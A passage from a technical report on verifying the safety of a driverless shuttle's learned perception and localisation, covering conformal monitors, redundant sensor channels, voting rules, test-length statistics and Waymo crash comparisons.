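The method has no guarantee and depends on the training matches resembling those in service. The researchers also tested it on two public datasets not used in training. The published precision and recall imply that on RobotCar, a set of city drives, it passed about 60% of wrong matches and rejected 12% of correct ones, and that on Nordland, a railway line in summer and winter, it passed 28% of wrong matches and rejected 53% of correct ones. The shuttle's monitor is allowed to pass only 0.01% of wrong matches.

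A second experiment used the verified matches from the last 1.5 m of travel, with wheel odometry measuring the distance travelled since the best match. With one recognition method, this reduced the largest error from 104 m to 33 m, and the robot could still report a position about 90% of the time. A strict threshold on image similarity, without the second network, reduced the largest error to 1 m, but the robot had a position only 25% of the time. The researchers prefer their network because it balances error and availability better, but the threshold was better for integrity, because a 33 m error puts the shuttle in another street.

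### Conformal warnings

Conformal prediction can guarantee an upper limit on a monitor's miss rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, start with recorded situations that turned out to be unsafe. Each has a safety score that was available beforehand, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. Suppose there are 99 records and the monitor warns whenever a new score is no higher than the highest recorded score. If the next unsafe situation is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. The monitor misses it only if its score is the highest, which has a probability of at most one in 100.

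The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the recorded cases and the new one would be equally likely in any order. It doesn't require Gaussian errors or a good safety score, although a poor score causes more false alarms. Luo and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 1% in many of their tests on driver warnings and robot grasping, most of which used about 50 unsafe examples.

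A miss probability of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 recorded failures. At one failure per 100 hours, the shuttles would need about a million hours to collect them. With fewer records, false alarms make the monitor nearly useless. Luo and colleagues prove that, with 1,000 records, warnings that depend only on the ranking of scores would be raised in at least 90% of safe situations. Bounding the position error directly would not save time, because a bound that errors may exceed once in a million hours also needs about a million hours of data.

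The guarantee also applies to each failure separately, not to a fleet's failures on the same day taken together. Luo and colleagues point out that misses can be correlated, so the monitors on a thousand shuttles might all miss failures on one foggy morning, even if they average one miss per 10,000 failures over the years.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle when nobody can define a safety score. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The monitor then warns whenever the robot comes too close to one of the stored unsafe states. With 25 stored failures, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%.

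Conformal methods can also put a margin around a detected object. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, enlarged the box around a detected runway to contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. In tests, the enlarged boxes did so 74% to 77% of the time and were on average 11% to 16% larger in each direction. The method would need about 40,000 calibration images to guarantee 99.99%, because it gives each of the four sides a quarter of the permitted error. It also covers only runways that the network has detected, so for the shuttle it could correct a badly placed box around a pedestrian but would not reveal a pedestrian the network had missed.

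### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors look for conditions in which the network is likely to be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three of them on a runway detector:

- A domain check used other sensors to confirm that the aircraft's position and angles were within the range for which the designers intended the system.
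- An image check measured brightness, saturation, edges and visual complexity, and rejected images with values that were rare in training.
- A feature check compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The table shows the two rates needed to set a requirement, calculated from the published results for these checks and for the place-matching network.

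| Monitor | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Domain check | 77% | 20% |
| Image check | 80% | 19% |
| Feature check | 80% | 8% |
| All three checks | 52% | 39% |
| Place-match network, RobotCar | 60% | 12% |
| Place-match network, Nordland | 28% | 53% |

The domain check rejected 23% of the images the network got wrong and 20% of those it got right, so it did little better than rejecting images at random. This is partly intentional, since the check should reject any image from outside the permitted domain, even if the network is right. For the shuttle, the check is also of little use when the vehicle's position is in doubt, because it depends on that position.

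The three checks together accepted 59% of the images, and the network was still wrong on 18% of those. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use. A monitor that misses 52% of failures would raise the tolerable rate at which the shuttle's localiser exceeds its limit from 10⁻⁶ to only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour.

None of these checks has a guaranteed miss rate. They are based on the assumption that unfamiliar images cause errors and familiar ones do not, but a network can process an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. In a second test, on artificially degraded images, the image check rejected every image with strong noise but missed 85% of the errors under moderate frosted-glass blur. In the densest fog it caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the correct images. Dario and colleagues accept such rejection rates because these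 conditions are rare, but where morning fog is common, they would often keep a shuttle out of service.

Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* that even a mediocre detector of deliberate attacks can help a robot.

### The budget for stops

Any stop triggered by an alarm can injure a standing passenger. Suppose, for illustration, that a gentle, controlled stop causes a serious injury one time in a million. One needless stop per 100 hours then causes 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour. This equals the whole localisation share, which undetected excursions have already used up.

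Justified alarms carry the same risk as false ones. If a localiser exceeds its limit once in 100 hours and the monitor catches nearly every case, the shuttle will stop about once in 100 hours even with no false alarms. The risk from stops therefore limits how unreliable the network may be, in addition to the limit set by the miss probability. Even with a perfect monitor, a localiser that failed once an hour would cause 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour through stops alone, ten times the shuttle's total harm budget.

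The operator must count injuries caused by stops against the half of the budget reserved for everything other than localisation and detection. The shuttle's budget allows 10⁻⁸ per hour for justified localisation stops and 10⁻⁹ for false ones. The allowance for false stops permits one false alarm per 1,000 hours, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per update. With three comparisons for each of 360 independent samples an hour, the three-landmark check would raise a false alarm about once in 930 hours, slightly more often than permitted. The true rate could be several times higher, because 360 is probably too low a count for false alarms.

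By contrast, a monitor that wrongly rejects 8% of updates would do so almost 3,000 times an hour. The shuttle could stop only after several rejections in a row, but they would all have to fall within the 0.4 s it has to detect a drift. Rejections tend to persist, as misses do, so waiting for four in a row would help much less than if they were independent, in which case the probability of four wrong rejections would be 0.08⁴ ≈ 0.00004.

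Availability figures can hide this problem. At 99.99% availability, the shuttle has no usable position for an average of 0.36 s per hour. If each gap lasts one second, that means 0.36 gaps per hour. Stopping for each one would produce more than thirty times the budgeted number of localisation stops, so the shuttle needs a way to bridge short gaps.

### Stopping without the failed sensor

After a localisation alarm, the shuttle has to continue from its last position using sensors that do not depend on the failed one. Wheel sensors and gyroscopes are enough for a short distance. Saleh and colleagues describe such motion sensors as accurate and fast but subject to drift, so the requirement has to state how far the vehicle may travel on them.

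The sideways error grows by the distance travelled times the heading error in radians. The table adds this growth to the 0.12 m that a drift may have reached when the alarm comes.

| Manoeuvre | Distance | Final error, heading within 0.4° | Final error, heading within 0.1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 4 m/s² | 17.5 m | 0.24 m | 0.15 m |
| Stop at 2 m/s² | 30 m | 0.33 m | 0.17 m |
| Continue for 1 s, then stop at 2 m/s² | 40 m | 0.40 m | 0.19 m |

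With a heading error of 0.4°, only the hard stop keeps the shuttle within the 0.28 m alert limit. The detection budget assumed that one hard stop in 10,000 seriously injures someone. At one justified alarm per 100 hours, hard stops would cause 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour, again ten times the total harm budget. The fallback must therefore hold its heading to about 0.1°. This allows gentle stops and lets the shuttle bridge a one-second gap, with at least 0.09 m left for the ordinary error present before the drift.

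Stopping on a tram track or level crossing can be more dangerous than driving on, and the extra second gives the shuttle only 10 m to clear it. The operator can mark such places in the map and require a lower protection level before the shuttle enters them.

Feldman and colleagues tested a different fallback on a quadcopter. When its planned path entered a region that the monitor classified as unsafe, the controller steered it back towards states recorded on earlier safe flights. This requires a reliable position estimate, so it can help when the plan is dangerous but not when localisation has failed.

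The shuttle also has to keep detecting people while it stops. If the failed camera was its only means of detecting them, the shuttle should immediately brake at 4 m/s², as it would for a pedestrian, because during a gentle stop it could not detect someone stepping out and brake harder. These stops count towards the limit of one needless hard stop in 10,000 hours from all causes.

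## Counting on redundant sensors and networks

A single network could meet the shuttle's detection limit only if it missed at most one pedestrian or cyclist in 500,000. Developers try to reach such rates by giving the vehicle several redundant *channels*, each with its own sensor and network, so that a person goes unnoticed only if several channels fail in the same encounter. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives the basic formula. If n networks each fail with probability p, and the system fails only when all of them do, the system's failure probability is pⁿ, provided the failures are independent.

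### Two sensors out of three

Werling and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three sensors detect the person. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians, the individual sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them.

A miss probability of zero for the first sensor would claim more than 1,000 encounters can support. The calculation therefore uses (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or three sensors miss the pedestrian:

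p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the combined system as a black box would require about 10⁵ stops without a failure to support the same figure. Testing the sensors separately reduces the data needed a hundredfold.

The prediction assumes that the sensors miss pedestrians independently, but the test recorded only three misses, too few to show whether misses tend to coincide. If one pedestrian in 10,000 were undetectable to two of the sensors at once, the true miss probability would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the prediction. A test with 1,000 pedestrians would still have a 90% chance of including no such person.

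BMW's limit for a partially blocked lane is stricter, at 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per event. Three equally good, independent channels could meet it even if each missed one obstacle in about 2,400. By the same formula, it would take about 2,400 faultless trials of each channel to support that miss rate, compared with two million trials of the complete system to support BMW's limit directly.

### When some misses are shared

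Suppose the shuttle has a camera channel and a lidar channel, and brakes if either detects a person. Each channel misses one person in 1,000 (an illustrative figure). If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss the same person is 10⁻⁶ per encounter, half the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The *beta-factor model* allows for common-cause failures, in which one condition disables both channels. If β is the share of each channel's misses that have such a cause, then

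misses per encounter = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Half |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | At the limit |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 times above |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 times above |

The shared fraction of failures has to stay near 0.1%, or the channels must improve. If the fraction were 1%, each channel could miss at most about one person in 5,100. Improving the channels also helps less when failures are shared, because halving each channel's miss rate p quarters the chance that both miss independently but only halves the chance of a shared miss.

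Failures of shared hardware can exceed the limit on their own. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes an architecture in which an arbiter chooses between several complete driving channels. The channels may share some sensors, but redundancy can require each to have some sensors of its own. If both shuttle channels depended on one camera, and dirt blinded it in one encounter in 100,000, the shuttle would fail to detect five times as many people as permitted.

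### What it costs to prove independence

At 95% confidence, a test without failures supports a failure rate of at most about three divided by the number of trials. To show directly that the two channels miss the same person no more than twice in a million encounters, developers therefore need 3 / (2 × 10⁻⁶) = 1.5 million encounters without a joint miss, the same number they would need to test the pair as one system.

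Measuring the dependence instead doesn't reduce the testing required. At the limit, the lidar misses 0.2% of the people whom the camera misses, half of them through common causes and half by coincidence. To show that the share is no higher than 0.2%, developers need 1,500 camera misses, with the lidar detecting the person in all of them. The camera misses one person in 1,000, so collecting those misses still takes 1.5 million encounters. At 0.1 encounters an hour, that is 15 million hours, or almost four years for a fleet of a thousand shuttles.

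Showing that each channel misses no more than one person in 1,000 takes only 3,000 encounters. Redundancy therefore cuts the test data needed by a factor of 500, but only if there is other support for assuming that the channels fail independently, such as sensors that work on different physical principles or tests of suspected common causes.

Such tests can be much cheaper than ordinary driving. If the camera misses one person in ten in heavy rain at night, developers can collect 1,500 camera misses from 15,000 staged encounters in those conditions. The result covers only heavy rain at night, so they would need to repeat the tests for every other condition that might affect both channels. Werling and colleagues divide their data by known common causes and estimate each sensor's failure probability separately within each group. They mention the beta-factor model as an alternative but warn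 that its parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures.

Redundancy also doesn't let developers relax their software process under ISO 26262. The standard permits a lower integrity level for redundant channels only if each channel could meet the safety requirement by itself, and Werling and colleagues point out that perception channels with a significant miss rate cannot do so.

### Inputs that are hard for every network

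Two networks can fail together even if nothing connects their hardware or their developers, because some people are hard for any network to detect. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect mathematically in 1985, for programs written in several versions. Applied to the shuttle, their model gives every encounter x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a network developed for the task misses the person. A network's overall miss probability p is the average of θ. Two separately developed networks both miss the person in encounter x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all encounters gives

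P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The result equals p² only if every encounter is equally difficult.

Suppose all misses occur in the 1% of encounters where someone in dark clothing crosses in the rain, and each network misses a tenth of those people. Each network's average miss rate is still one in 1,000, but both networks miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴ of encounters, a hundred times the rate for independent failures. A third such network would reduce this to 10⁻⁵ and a fourth to 10⁻⁶, the rate two networks would achieve if their failures were independent. With two networks, the shuttle meets its limit only if the misses are spread evenly over at least half of all encounters.

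Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programs were not neural networks, so the measured rates don't apply to learned perception, but the experiment shows that using separate development teams doesn't guarantee independent failures.

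Using different sensors can change the difficulties themselves. If θ₁ applies to the camera and θ₂ to the lidar, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same encounters tend to be hard for both sensors, and negative if encounters that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A pair with negative covariance performs better than two independent channels. This is the best argument for combining different kinds of sensor, but whether it applies depends on which conditions affect each sensor.

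### Weather, training data and labels

*Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023) reports that fog impairs object recognition from camera images, while rain and snow impair lidar's distance measurements. Different sensors can compensate for some of these problems, but a wet, foggy evening could affect both cameras and lidar.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, argues that sensors impaired by the same condition need not miss the same objects. Radar works well in bad weather but can react wrongly to metal objects, which rarely confuse a camera. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar reports false ones, because particles in the air reflect its light.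 Nearby droplets could plausibly cause these false reports, but they also weaken the light returning from a pedestrian further away, so lidar can miss people in fog too. The paper gives no measured rate of joint failures.

Different types of sensor can share a weakness. In Werling and colleagues' system, the radar and lidar software sometimes has difficulty separating stationary objects from the background, so both are more likely to miss the same object. Driving speed can also affect all the channels. In their simulation of the partially blocked lane, all three detected the obstacle at shorter distances when the car drove faster. The simulated risk was more than ten times the total injury budget, mainly because of speed. They therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Slowing down made the task easier for every channel, which adding a fourth sensor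 would not have done.

Training data can also cause redundant networks to fail together. If two networks learn from recordings that contain no one on a mobility scooter, both may fail to recognise such a person. BMW therefore trains the networks for its three sensors on separately collected datasets and checks the shared training and evaluation tools for errors. Separate datasets prevent one faulty recording from affecting every channel, but datasets from the same roads can still omit the same rare types of road user. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a simpler perception path that uses no AI. Gaps in training data cannot affect that path, although fog can still affect its sensors.

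Errors in the labels are particularly hard to find. Developers often create reference data by having people label recordings from the sensors under test. Hoss and colleagues point out that such labels can hardly include road users hidden from those sensors. If both shuttle channels and the labeller miss a pedestrian, the test records the road as empty. Testers therefore need an independent reference, such as a roadside camera, to measure joint misses.

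Published failure rates help little with any of this. Richter and colleagues found that manufacturers rarely publish test data. One widely used compilation took its radar figure from a 1954 publication and its lidar and camera figures from a source that called them arbitrary. Richter and colleagues' own estimate for a combined camera and lidar system is also doubtful. They converted an accuracy of 99.16% on 8,000 frames into 0.114 failures per hour by treating the accuracy as the probability of no failure during the whole 267-second recording. If 99.16% is the share of correct frames, the system made about 67 errors in that time, or about 900 an hour.

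### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Many developers combine the data from all sensors before building a world model. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, argues that such a system may fail when mud covers one camera, because the software relies on having every sensor. Mobileye, where Weast was a vice president, instead builds one subsystem that can drive with cameras alone and another that can drive with radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that each subsystem needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that combines the data early. Another Mobileye page, *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, gives the figure for the combined system as millions of hours, which makes the saving much smaller.

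Weast calculates that two subsystems with 10⁴ hours between failures would together achieve 10⁸ hours. But multiplying hours by hours does not give hours. The calculation also needs the duration of each failure:

joint failures per hour = 2 × λ₁ × λ₂ × duration

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the two failure rates per hour. With 10⁻⁴ failures per hour in each subsystem, Weast's result is correct if a failure lasts half an hour. If failures last one second, independent failures would coincide about once in 180 billion hours. But if 1% of failures had a common cause, the subsystems would fail together about once in a million hours, ten times Weast's target rate of once in 10⁷ hours.

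He also overstates how much driving it would take to test the complete system. Driving 10 million hours at 30 miles an hour covers 300 million miles, not the 30 billion he gives. A thousand shuttles could do this in two and a half years, although they would already have to be in service.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the argument more carefully by allowing for some dependence. Their system has three subsystems and follows the majority. For any two of them, the probability of a joint error may be up to c times what independence would give:

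P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p and reports a false one with probability at most p, the majority makes either error with probability at most 6cp². The paper concludes that about 10⁵ test examples per subsystem could replace 10⁹ for the complete system.

This requires c to stay small. If two channels each miss one person in 1,000 and share 1% of their misses, c is about 11. If they improve to one miss in 100,000 and still share 1%, c rises to about 1,000. They then fail together at least 10⁻⁷ of the time, a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁹. Testing each channel on 100,000 examples could not rule out this joint failure rate, because each would make only about one error.

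Hoss and colleagues noted in 2021 that work on Mobileye's definitions of dangerous misses and false detections was mostly theoretical, and they knew of no demonstration on real data. Like Mobileye, Werling and colleagues prefer different sensors and separate testing, but they hold that using sensors with different working principles can reduce but not eliminate the influences they share, so a risk calculation has to model those that remain. Mobileye also uses different methods within its camera subsystem, such as recognising a vehicle by its appearance and locating it by triangulation from several cameras. This protects against errors in one method, but heavy fog would degrade the images for both.

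Separate subsystems also let a vehicle keep driving when one fails, though the shuttle could do so only briefly. With one channel left, it misses one person in 1,000, which is 500 times the limit. When both channels work, the chance that they independently miss the same person already uses half of the limit. The other half would allow single-channel driving for 0.1% of the time, or four hours in a 4,000-hour year. That is enough time to reach a safe place to stop, but not to finish the day's service.

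### Voting rules

Voting rules differ in how they balance missed people against needless hard stops. In the table, each channel misses one person in 1,000. The shuttle passes 100 roadside objects an hour, and each channel mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a person in the shuttle's path. Errors are independent, and all figures are illustrative.

| Rule for a hard stop | Missed people per encounter | Needless hard stops per hour |
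|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| Either of two | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻² |
| Both of two | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Any of three | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻² |
| Two of three | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All three | 3 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| **Shuttle's limit** | **2 × 10⁻⁶** | **10⁻⁴** |

None of the rules meets both limits, but braking when two of three channels detect someone comes close. It would meet both if each channel missed no more than one person in about 1,200. Braking when either of two channels detects someone meets the limit on misses but causes 200 times as many hard stops as allowed. Mobileye multiplies the miss probabilities of its two subsystems, which is valid only if the car responds to either one. In that case, their false detections add up. Weast treats false detections as a matter of comfort as long as following drivers keep a safe distance, but this overlooks the shuttle's standing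 passengers.

No voting rule helps if all three channels miss the same person, but the choice of rule matters a great deal if only radar and lidar share a weakness. When both miss someone standing still, two-out-of-three voting overrides a camera that has correctly detected that person. Suppose radar and lidar both miss one such person in 10,000. Two-out-of-three voting would then miss at least one in 10,000, while a shuttle that braked whenever any one channel detected a person would miss about one in ten million, assuming the camera independently misses one in 1,000.

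The shuttle could combine the rules by slowing gently when one channel detects a person and braking hard when two do. A camera detection from far enough away would then stop the shuttle even if the other two channels missed the person. At the table's rates, the shuttle would slow needlessly about once every 33 hours. If every slowdown ended in a complete stop, and one gentle stop in a million seriously injured someone, this would add 3 × 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour. Together with the injuries already allowed for other needless stops and for localisation alarms, that would leave no allowance for planning or brake failures. The rule is therefore acceptable only if most slowdowns end within a second or two, once later images have ruled out a person.

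If two position estimates differ by a metre, at least one is wrong, but the shuttle cannot determine which, so it needs a third estimate or has to stop. Estimates can also agree and still be wrong. If the camera and the lidar both find their position on the same map, and roadworks have moved the lane, they can give the same wrong position relative to the real lane. Wheel sensors and gyroscopes would not reveal this error, because the shuttle's motion still matches its position estimates.

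## Testing whether the requirement is met

The most direct way to test the shuttle is to drive it and count failures. The limits are so strict that a passing test will usually have none, so developers need to know how many failure-free hours or encounters are enough.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, it gets through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers choose n so that a system exactly at the limit would pass by luck only 5% of the time:

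(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is −3.00 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. For a failure rate of λ per hour, the same reasoning gives 3/λ hours without a failure. The table shows the rule applied to the shuttle and to its fleet of a thousand vehicles, which together drive 4 million hours a year.

| Requirement | Limit | Failure-free test | Time for the fleet |
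|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 7.5 years |
| Missed pedestrians and cyclists | 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter | 1.5 million encounters, or 15 million hours | 3.75 years |
| Undetected excursions | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours | 9 months |

A single failure raises the required testing from 3/p to 4.7/p, or 47 million hours for serious injuries. Systems that are safer than required also often fail the test. A shuttle twice as safe as required would cause 1.5 serious injuries on average in 30 million hours, so it has only a 22% chance of causing none and passing. A shuttle ten times as safe as required would pass 74% of the time.

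Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, used this kind of arithmetic in 1993 to argue that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. At aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the test would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record predicts. If testers start with no opinion about the failure rate and see no failures in T hours, the probability of another t hours without one is

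T / (T + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches them. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap", because a developer who treats the vehicle as a black box can't collect the evidence for approval before putting a large fleet on the road.

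### Calculating the whole from tests of the parts

BMW's approach to this problem is to test the sensors separately and calculate the vehicle's risk by simulation. This requires less data as long as the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues demonstrate the method on the example of the partially blocked lane, using invented data.

The work starts with *factor screening*, track experiments to find out which conditions affect a sensor. The engineers suspect the blocking vehicle's offset, its angle, the automated car's speed and rain. In the first 100 runs, they change one factor at a time and find that offset and speed matter. In a second series, they try all 16 combinations six times each. From these 96 runs, they find that the angle also has an effect, whose size depends on speed, and they get confidence intervals about a third narrower than in the first series. They record the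 raw sensor data so that they can run later software versions on it.

They then fit a statistical model to each part, such as the detection distance at a given speed and offset. A *Bayesian network* links the models in a graph that shows which quantities influence others. For example, rain can shorten the detection distance and lengthen the braking distance in the same simulated encounter, so treating the two effects as independent would underestimate the risk.

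Next, a computer draws 100,000 artificial encounters from the network and calculates the impact speed and probability of injury in each. The result is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ severe injuries per encounter, with a 95% interval of ± 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter in 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which exceeds the risk budget. A sensitivity analysis then identifies which inputs contribute most to the risk. In this case, the car's speed contributes far more than the accuracy of its braking.

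The interval accounts only for sampling error. A hundred times as many samples would make it ten times narrower, even if the model were wrong. The result is valid only if the model includes the conditions that cause failures. Factor screening assumes that a few factors and simple combinations of them explain most of the variation in the results. That is reasonable for an average detection distance, but less so for rare complete misses, since 96 runs are unlikely to reveal a condition that causes one vehicle in 10,000 to be missed.

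A simulated crash rate can also leave out perception. *TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 simulated episodes and estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, more than 2,000 times the human rate it used for comparison. The simulator gave the planner the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the result concerns planning and does not include the effect of perception errors.

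### Testing rare scenarios more often

Most simulated encounters are easy and say little about failures. *Importance sampling* tests difficult conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

weight = frequency in service / frequency in the test

For example, one in 1,000 of the shuttle's encounters might take place in heavy rain at night. If the network misses one person in 1,000 in those conditions and nobody otherwise, it misses one person per million encounters overall. If testers set half of the simulated encounters in heavy rain at night, they see a miss about once in 2,000 encounters. Each miss has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is again 0.002 / 2,000 = 10⁻⁶. Werling and colleagues recommend such techniques for simulations that run the vehicle's real software, which are too slow for millions of samples.

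The method needs the true frequency of each condition. If heavy rain at night accounts for one encounter in 200 rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the estimate is five times too low. The simulated images also have to cause the same errors as real ones. The reduction in testing depends mainly on the assumption that almost all failures happen in the chosen conditions. To show from tests alone that the network misses no more than two people in a million in the other 99.9% of encounters, developers would again need to test it on 1.5 million of those encounters.

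### Using evidence from before the test

Developers usually start with some opinion about the failure rate, perhaps based on the record of an earlier version or confidence in their development process. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets them count such evidence by stating only one belief about the failure rate. The method then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that belief.

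Suppose the shuttle's developers are 90% sure that it causes at most 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour, a tenth of the limit. The least favourable case puts this 90% exactly at 10⁻⁸ and the remaining 10% just above 10⁻⁷, where a dangerous shuttle is most likely to survive the test. After T hours without a serious injury, their confidence that the shuttle meets its limit is at least

0.9 × e^(−10⁻⁸ × T) / (0.9 × e^(−10⁻⁸ × T) + 0.1 × e^(−10⁻⁷ × T))

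| Initial confidence in 10⁻⁸ per hour | Injury-free hours needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how strongly the required test length depends on the initial belief. Starting from 90% confidence makes the test less than a third as long as the rule of three requires, but the developers have to justify the 90%. This is hard for a newly trained network because good development practice has no known relationship to a failure rate of 10⁻⁸. An earlier version's record is better evidence if the new version differs only slightly.

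### Extrapolating from large errors and near misses

Localisation engineers can learn from errors that come close to the limit without exceeding it. Under fairly general conditions, errors above a high threshold follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. The rate of errors beyond the alert limit is then approximately

r × (1 + ξ × (limit − threshold) / s)^(−1/ξ)

where r is the rate of separate errors above the threshold, s measures how far they typically exceed it, and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential. For illustration, the shuttle's error exceeds 0.10 m once an hour, s is 1.3 cm and the alert limit is 0.28 m.

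| Tail shape ξ | Calculated rate beyond 0.28 m | Compared with the limit of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | At the limit |
| 0.05 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 27 times above |
| 0.10 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 170 times above |

A thousand hours of driving would produce about a thousand such errors. That would give an estimate of ξ to within about 0.06, which is not precise enough to distinguish the first two rows. The extrapolation also assumes that errors of 0.28 m have the same causes as errors of 0.12 m, so it cannot cover cases where the system matches the vehicle to the wrong street.

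Testers can take a similar shortcut for obstacle detection by counting near misses. If one near miss in 100,000 led to a serious injury (an illustrative ratio), the shuttle's limit of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour would correspond to one near miss in 100 hours. Testers could check that rate in 10,000 hours, during which they would expect about 100 near misses.

A ratio of near misses to collisions taken from human drivers probably doesn't hold for the vehicle under test. Human drivers often notice a pedestrian late and brake hard, which produces many near misses for each collision. A network that never detects a certain person doesn't trigger braking, so the collision comes without any earlier near misses. A better measure for the shuttle is how many images before the last braking point it first detected each person. A rise in late detections would be an early warning, but the measure would still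 leave out people the network never detects.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless taxis have covered roughly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Per million miles, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with any injury, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 0.21.

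The table gives the crash counts that Waymo publishes or that can be calculated from its percentages. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts and assume the human rate is known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
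| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier comparisons that Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in peer-reviewed journals. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the second study also found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern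 assistance systems.

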